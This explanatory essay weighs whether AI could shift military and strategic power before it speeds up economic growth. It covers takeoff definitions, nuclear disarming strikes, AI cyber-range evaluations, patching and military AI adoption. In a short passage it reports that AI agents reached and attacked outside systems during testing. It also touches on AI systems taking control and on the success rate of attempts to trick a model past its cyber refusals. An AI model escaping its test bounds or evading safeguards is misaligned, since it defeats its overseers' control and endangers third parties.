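AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from little influence in the world to overwhelming influence. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the speed of takeoff by how fast world output grows. By his definition, as AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

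Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, since a four-year doubling needs average growth of about 19 percent a year. Growth of 3, 10, 30 and 50 percent in successive years, followed by 100 percent, would count as a slow takeoff. Christiano expects AI that is merely very powerful to speed up growth before incredibly powerful AI exists, and he thinks growth is a good indicator of other big effects, including large military advantages. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

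In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than GDP. He is mainly worried about AI systems taking control, rather than one state overtaking another, but several of his examples apply to both.

In one scenario, a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run acts as the power behind a political faction. At that price it would hardly affect the economy. Even if it did the work of a thousand people who each earn $100,000 a year, it would cost more than three times as much as they do. But a government could easily afford it. A year of running it would cost about 0.25% of the roughly $140 billion that, according to Pruet and colleagues, the US Department of Defense was due to spend on research, development and testing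 in 2025.

Cost alone might give the government only a short head start. If efficiency tripled every year, in line with the older estimate for AI algorithms, the system would become cheaper than those thousand workers in a little over a year. Most of the delay before the economy changed would have to come from reorganisation and construction.

In another case, superpowers in a kind of cold war keep their best AI research to themselves, so nobody can buy technology that could raise growth. This is quite plausible for weapons research but less plausible for everything else, because a government would give up a great deal of tax revenue by withholding the technology, and could let firms use a restricted version instead.

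Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, he says, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Individual conquests could be very fast, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

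The example shows that large shifts in power can happen without an industrial boom. It is weaker evidence that the outcome was settled by 1700. Qing China was still independent and very powerful then, and Britain forced it to open more ports only in the 1840s, with the help of steamships. Disease also helped the conquerors of the Americas, regardless of their technology, by killing a large part of the population.

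Kokotajlo's main claim is that the point of no return and faster growth have different causes and different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time. He calls his arguments inconclusive, warns against relying heavily on historical analogies, and accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. He also agrees that the stock market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than GDP.

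He considers the objection that AI has far more ways to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that faster growth might require automating, say, 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to cause at least one point of no return. The 30 percent is a guess, but the reply is sensible. A few profitable uses can appear early without moving world output, as AI companies' revenues already show.

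### Breaking one link

Weak links are usually a reason to expect AI to change things slowly, but Jones points out that they may also speed up the harm. An attacker only has to break one link in the chain, whereas an economy has to improve nearly all of them to get the full benefit of AI. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, was lost because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Jones worries that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

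The elasticity formula shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a company performs ten equally costly tasks, one of which is processing payments. Each task starts at a level of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, output relative to its starting level is

10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the amounts of each task the company gets done. If AI makes payment processing free and unlimited, that task's term falls to zero and output rises to 10/9, a gain of 11 percent. If an attack cuts payment processing by 90 percent, its term rises to 10 and output falls to 10/19, a loss of 47 percent.

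| What happens to payments | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Become unlimited | +11 percent | +5 percent |
| Fall by half | −9 percent | −14 percent |
| Fall by 90 percent | −47 percent | −74 percent |
| Stop | −100 percent | −100 percent |

A lower elasticity makes the gain smaller and the damage larger. So people who expect slow growth because tasks are hard to replace have an extra reason to worry about sabotage.

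The formula exaggerates the damage from a brief attack, because companies keep backups and can postpone some of their work. If payments stopped completely for two weeks, a company would lose at most 4 percent of a year's output. To keep output down, the attacker would have to break the system again after each repair, or break something slow to replace, such as a large power transformer. An attacker that can hurt a rival may still be unable to control it, especially if the rival can hit back.

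### Would a lead of a few years be decisive?

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, is a much higher standard than being able to win most wars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave the state's rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's standard.

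Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would bring the monopoly. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He puts that advantage at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

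Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress is ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace. He thinks a lead of months might be decisive if AI improves very quickly, because superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's forces before the leading side had built any new weapons.

But the coalition had also spent those decades manufacturing the weapons and training people to use them, and it had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A superintelligence might produce 30 years of weapon designs in three years, while the army still had very few of the weapons. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that frictions could slow things down, but thinks armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

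Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the leader in superintelligence to be able to destroy even a nuclear arsenal, by finding submarines, sending in swarms of tiny drones, and building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If he is wrong, the leader might still dominate any conflict short of nuclear war, but a nuclear-armed rival could resist any demand that threatened its survival.

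### What a disarming strike would need

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles, and would probably need some combination of these.

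| Obstacle | How AI might help | Why it remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data; guide underwater drones | Huge, noisy oceans; quiet submarines; decoys |
| Mobile launchers | Search satellite images and predict movements | Tunnels, netting, decoys and attacks on satellites |
| Command systems | Find software flaws; delay warnings and orders | Separate backup systems; deep bunkers; standing orders |
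| Surviving missiles | Improve tracking; design cheaper interceptors | Cheap decoys; less than half an hour to respond |

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. But the United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because those submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

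Mobile launchers look like a better target for AI, since the United States probably has more satellite and other data than its analysts can examine. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search or bombard. But the owner could respond with netting, decoys or faster trucks, none of which requires an AI as good as the attacker's.

Of these routes, only cyber attacks on command systems need little construction, so they best fit the argument that power can shift before the economy grows. They are also the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts. An attacker couldn't test its malware on the real networks without risking detection, and a detected intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear war. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack might mainly buy time for strikes on the weapons themselves. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation.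 British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger one automatically.

The attacker also needs near-perfect results, because a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all of them only about one time in three. For a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, its chance of missing each target could be no more than about one in 11,000. Real failures would probably be correlated, because a decoy that worked once might work everywhere. That would make complete success more likely than if the chances were independent, but failure much worse.

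A superintelligence might find a new way to disarm a rival country. It would still have to persuade a president that it had found every weapon, and nobody could rehearse the attack. The president might reasonably refuse to risk losing several cities to weapons that survived.

### What recent studies conclude

Most of the specialists doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible soon, though they differ on how much a very fast takeoff would change this. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a cycle of measures and countermeasures, with possible periods of vulnerability. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such a strike (*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025).

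AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", which helps deterrence hold by improving deception. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same phrase for a threat to deterrence, because deception can also confuse the defender. Geist's version seems more relevant to a rival trying to hide launchers, because the attacker needs accurate information about every one of them.

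RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, is more open to a sudden breakthrough. Mitre, who works there, told the US Senate in 2025 that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a cyber attack that could completely disable a retaliatory cyber attack. That would be a big advantage, but it would not prevent nuclear retaliation. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* treats wonder weapons separately from the slower shift in power that would follow as armed forces adopted AGI at scale. Mitre said in a June 2025 talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that no wonder weapon yet existed.

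*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that defenders would have time to respond, as the usual reassurance assumes. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, well beyond what the submarines' designers had planned for. A navy could deploy netting and decoys much sooner than a new submarine, but they would do little to help once its submarines could be detected.

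Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

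His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending contest. The defender would win if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price. He predicts a tenfold fall, which would only make the two prices equal, though a much richer country might still win at equal prices.

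Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up between about half and two thirds of spending, so making both free would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some evidence that such savings are possible. Devices that measure which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000, although their physical components may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold fall would require similar savings across nearly everything a missile defence system uses.

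These capabilities could be dangerous even if they didn't work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could suffer if a state believed its rival could find its weapons, because it might put its missiles on higher alert or build many more of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, see serious risks in a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the extra risks might make leaders more cautious.

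### Control, countermeasures and factories

Winning battles doesn't guarantee political control. Weisiger cites Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had far more military power than its opponents but could not impose the governments it wanted. He thinks AI propaganda might even harden resistance, because people would learn to distrust any message that suited the enemy. This is a good objection to predictions of world domination but a weaker one to the claim that power could shift early, because a state can gain a lot by stopping a rival from acting, even if it doesn't govern the rival's territory.

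Rivals would also adapt. In Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger adds that in war even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose, because opponents make themselves unpredictable. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a gamble that could have failed if French and British generals had reacted faster. A superintelligence might choose better gambles, but they could still fail.

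He is less convincing on cyber attacks when he says that AI would have no reliable way past an air gap, which means keeping a computer off any outside network. The Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick. But an operation like that takes preparation and some human help, so it doesn't show that AI could disable a whole country at will.

New weapons need factories, and armed forces would have to keep replacing what they lost. This would slow strategic change, but it could still come before economic change because a military programme can be tiny compared with the economy. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. It would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, or a little over half a percent of current American GDP each year. Even a programme several times as large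 could be complete while most of the economy was still reorganising.

The leader's bigger problem is that large construction projects are hard to hide. Suppose the leader reaches superintelligence a year before its rival, and both need three years to build the weapons. The leader would still have them a year earlier. But for much of those three years the rival could watch the satellites going up, and it could add launchers and decoys or attack before the system was ready.

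## Cyber evidence: tests, incidents and the speed of defence

Cyber operations need less diffusion than any other strategic use of AI. They have no customers to win over, and once one copy of an AI can attack a network, its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for. The targets are already online because their owners connected them for other reasons. A rival also can't watch an AI system preparing to break into its networks, as it can watch satellites being launched.

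Researchers can also test AI's cyber skills today. A small team can build a fake company network in a few months and let an AI attack it, whereas nobody can test a missile defence that doesn't exist.

### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates new models, has run the most informative tests, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

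In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much in ten attempts each, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better. But the newer version also became the first model to finish a second range, built around industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

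AISI also estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

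It is hard to say how much better, because the test has too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI has timed only a few people on those six. To compare models over time, it also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The results therefore understate what the newest models can do, since attempts on the ranges are allowed 40 times as many tokens.

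The early ranges were also too easy, because nobody was defending them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two such models had solved it.

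| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Three separate domains with strong security controls |
| Planned route for the attacker | Yes, in 32 steps | None |
| Automated defences | No | Yes |
| Human or AI defenders | No | No |
| Starting point | Already inside | Further inside than intended, but without login details |
| Best result | 6 of 10 (newer Claude Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
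| Other results | 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | 11 of 11 completed runs (GPT-6 Astra); none (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Mathur reports the run counts for Zero Energy in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Luck can't explain these results, since twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78 percent.

The runs were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs, so a shortage of data centres would hardly slow a cyber campaign.

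However, Zero Energy differs from real networks in important ways. It had no defenders to detect the intruder and shut it out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and it had to turn off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. The network also had no real users or cloud services, although most organisations have both. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

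He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

Irregular, a private evaluator, found a similar mixture of strength and weakness. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use the model to do real damage, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100 percent on Irregular's network attack tasks and 52 percent on evasion, or avoiding detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94 and 51 percent. The evasion score may matter most in a contest between states, because defenders monitor the networks that a state cares about.

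### Restricted releases

OpenAI's safety rules include a Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and in September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. AISI's later results fit the second condition quite well, but Irregular's don't clearly fit either one.

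The company then released Astra but gave only a limited group of testers its full cyber abilities, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. For everyone else, the model is supposed to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time when testers tried to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

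Anthropic had already held Mythos Preview back from general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

### How long a lead lasts

This kind of head start ends when someone releases a similar model without restrictions. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

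The estimate depends mostly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, but got only as far on the cyber ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which gives some support to the shorter lag.

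Open models can also be much cheaper to run. A long attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

If open models' lag stays the same, they should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh expects this sometime in 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, so catching up could take longer.

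At today's pace, a lead of 4 to 7 months in AI would give a state little advantage. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every 4.7 months, the leader's models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's. But if an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, the same lead would equal 40 to 70 months of progress at today's pace.

The lag might not stay the same, either. Developers of open models can learn from published research and from the output of closed models, and they would lose much of this help if the leader kept its best systems secret. But a rival state might steal those systems and close the gap in a day. AISI's figure describes the gap between models that companies have released, so it doesn't measure how far apart two governments' secret programmes would be.

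### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale campaign of its kind conducted almost entirely by AI. It also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has an interest in making the threat sound large. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AI companies' agents also reached and attacked outside systems during testing in 2026.

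Ordinary attackers are using AI too. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and some took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited old weaknesses and did nothing a human attacker couldn't have done. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Restrictions on the most capable models did little to prevent these attacks. Many attackers used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

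The best-known case is the attack in late November on the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's biggest-spending government department. The department took several services offline for days but kept paying pensions and benefits, and it found no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). The prime minister said the attack appeared to be AI-enabled, but the government has not identified the attacker or the AI tools, so the attack is weak evidence of what AI can do.

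National figures up to the summer don't show a surge in serious attacks. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It had counted 204 the year before. Changes in how the centre classifies incidents might explain some of the fall. The count also ends just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, although Mythos Preview had existed for almost five months by then.

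### Patching is a form of diffusion

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders have to write a fix, called a patch, and get it installed on every affected machine. Patches spread much like any other technology, because installing them depends on millions of separate owners with limited budgets, old equipment and other priorities.

Organisations can remain vulnerable after a fix is available because they still have to install it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 that protected against WannaCry, a piece of malware that spread around the world that May, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

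Attackers have become quicker since then. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Another company, VulnCheck, found that attacks had begun on or before the day the flaw became public for nearly a third of the flaws it first saw attackers use in the first half of 2025.

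Defenders are slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches examined flaws in the devices that connect company networks to the internet. Organisations fully fixed only 54 percent of these flaws within the year, and the median fix took 32 days. Most of these organisations knew that attackers were looking for such flaws.

These figures suggest that a head start of 4 to 7 months before similar abilities reach open models would greatly help organisations that fix flaws within about a month, but not those that still haven't fixed them after a year. Attackers can choose to target the slowest organisations, which makes these similar to Jones's weak links.

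The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. That's realistic for a web browser or a cloud service, where one company can update everybody's software at once. Hospital staff may first need to check that a patch won't break a scanner, and a power station may have to wait for its next planned shutdown. Some equipment in energy and water systems is so old that nobody makes patches for it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes such weaknesses to years of "tech on the cheap".

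Installing patches without testing them has risks too. In July 2024, without any attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations.

A superintelligence could remove much of the delay. It could find flaws before attackers do, write patches, test them on a copy of each hospital's network and explain the changes to staff. It might rewrite old software to eliminate whole classes of flaw. Defenders would have an advantage because they have the source code and can inspect their own systems openly. But they would still have to replace equipment that can't run the new software, and each owner would have to agree to let an AI make the changes.

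A government with the only superintelligence would also have to choose between patching the software flaws it finds and keeping them secret for attacks, because its rivals use many of the same operating systems and network devices as its own hospitals and banks. Releasing a patch would show everyone where the flaw was, and rivals could install it too. Keeping the flaw secret would leave the government's own citizens exposed to anyone else who found it. The government could quietly protect a few military networks, but it could hardly do the same for a whole economy.

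### Maschmeyer's trade-off

A country with many unpatched systems may still be hard to defeat by hacking them. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that cyber operations rarely achieve much strategically because attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. A fast operation leaves little time to learn how the target works, so its effects are likely to be small or unpredictable. A more damaging one takes longer to prepare and gives the defender more chances to discover it. Pursuing both speed and damage makes the effects harder to control.

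Maschmeyer based this on Russian operations against Ukraine, which he found did little to advance Russia's aims. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it by hand within about six hours. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did far more damage, an estimated $10 billion worldwide, but it spread well beyond Ukraine and hit companies in Russia.

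Superintelligence would almost certainly weaken the first part of this trade-off. Attackers have needed months largely because people take that long to understand an unfamiliar network, but GPT-6.2 Astra understood Zero Energy well enough in 15 hours. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, although it doubts that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want.

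Control is a harder problem. A superintelligence could build a replica of a power grid and rehearse the attack thousands of times, but the replica might leave out a backup line that never appeared on any plan, or an engineer who decides to disconnect everything. Better reasoning can reduce such surprises but can't supply facts that nobody has collected. The attacker also has to control its own AI, and the agents that strayed outside their tests in 2026 suggest this won't be easy. A government might hesitate to attack if it could not be sure where its AI would stop.

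The largest change may be in how many targets an attacker can hit at once. Suppose a country has 20 repair crews, and each needs six hours to restore a substation. The crews could restore 20 disabled substations in six hours, but 1,000 would take them twelve and a half days. Maschmeyer's cases involved small teams of skilled people who could prepare only a few such operations at a time. They provide little evidence about an attacker that could prepare a thousand at once and stay hidden until all of them were ready.

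Twelve days without electricity would be a disaster, but it wouldn't make the country surrender. Its government could retaliate, and its nuclear forces have their own power supplies. The attacker would gain most by using those days for something else, such as an invasion, which its armed forces would need to have prepared.

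## Military evidence: how quickly armed forces turn AI into power

How soon AI makes armed forces stronger depends heavily on whether they run better software on equipment they already have, buy cheap new hardware such as drones, or develop new classes of weapon.

| Use of AI | What it needs | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|
| Software for intelligence, planning and targeting | Data, secure computers, permission | About nine years for the first big system, perhaps months for a better model inside it |
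| Cheap drones | Parts, modest factories, pilots | Under a year to first use; two or three years to millions, in wartime |
| New classes of weapon | Tests, production lines, reorganised units | 7 to 16 years in peacetime; about three in the Manhattan Project |

These lags come from a handful of cases, and none of them involved anything close to a superintelligence.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google, the original partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It marks possible targets and suggests a weapon for each. American forces used it during the 2021 Kabul airlift and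 in 2022 to send target coordinates to Ukraine.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. As many people joined in those eight months, which included a war with Iran, as in the almost nine years before. Tom's Hardware reported 20,000 active users in March, so the sources are evidently counting different things. Also in March, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

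AI has made military targeting much faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Tom's Hardware reports that one army corps used roughly 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war.

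The number of strikes rose much less. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have produced the whole list in under three days. Something else must have limited the strikes, presumably aircraft, munitions and the people who approve strikes. Weak links like these limit output in Jones and Tonetti's model. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, says the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

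Nobody outside the programme knows how often Maven was right. In 2024 it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). It may well have improved since. But 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have less than three minutes per target if they had to check 5,000 in a day. One American strike hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to an AI error. Faster software doesn't correct bad data, and it gives people less time to notice the errors.

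### Frontier models on classified networks

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight. Steckler says Claude reportedly played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although its role isn't clear.

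The 30-day rule is only a target. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that no defence official surveyed in mid-2026 reported a time under six months. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

Still, Maven's nine years are probably a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would take. Much of that time was spent connecting data, winning over users and securing funding. Claude could be added to a system that already had the data connections, the users and the money. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A superintelligence that arrived now could use the same connections if officials trusted it with them.

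### Drones in Ukraine

Many people doubted President Zelensky when he first promised that Ukraine would make a million drones a year. In July 2026 he said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* estimate about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as production capacity, which may explain part of the gap if factories are making less than they could. But a Ukrainian serviceman interviewed in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* expects 8 to 9 million small piloted drones alone.

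Steckler estimates that Ukraine was using roughly 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year, which fits better with the lower estimate for 2025. By the analysts' figures, drone output is now doubling every 1.7 to 3.1 years, which is fast for a country under bombardment but slower than American aircraft production grew in the Second World War.

AI makes each drone more useful. Russian jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, so Ukrainian companies have added software that keeps a drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. One company sells such a module for $300. Steckler cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though their precision remains low. If a drone costs $500 and 15 percent get through, each one that arrives costs about $3,300. The module raises the price of a drone to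 $800, but if 75 percent then get through, the cost per arrival falls to about $1,070. Five times as many drones would arrive with no increase in drone production.

Ukraine also approves new equipment quickly. Its defence ministry cleared 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, according to UA.News. Makers can test drones at the front and update their software as the enemy adapts. Some changes use simpler technology, such as the fibre-optic cable that many drones now trail, which nobody can jam. Every one of these systems still needs at least one human pilot.

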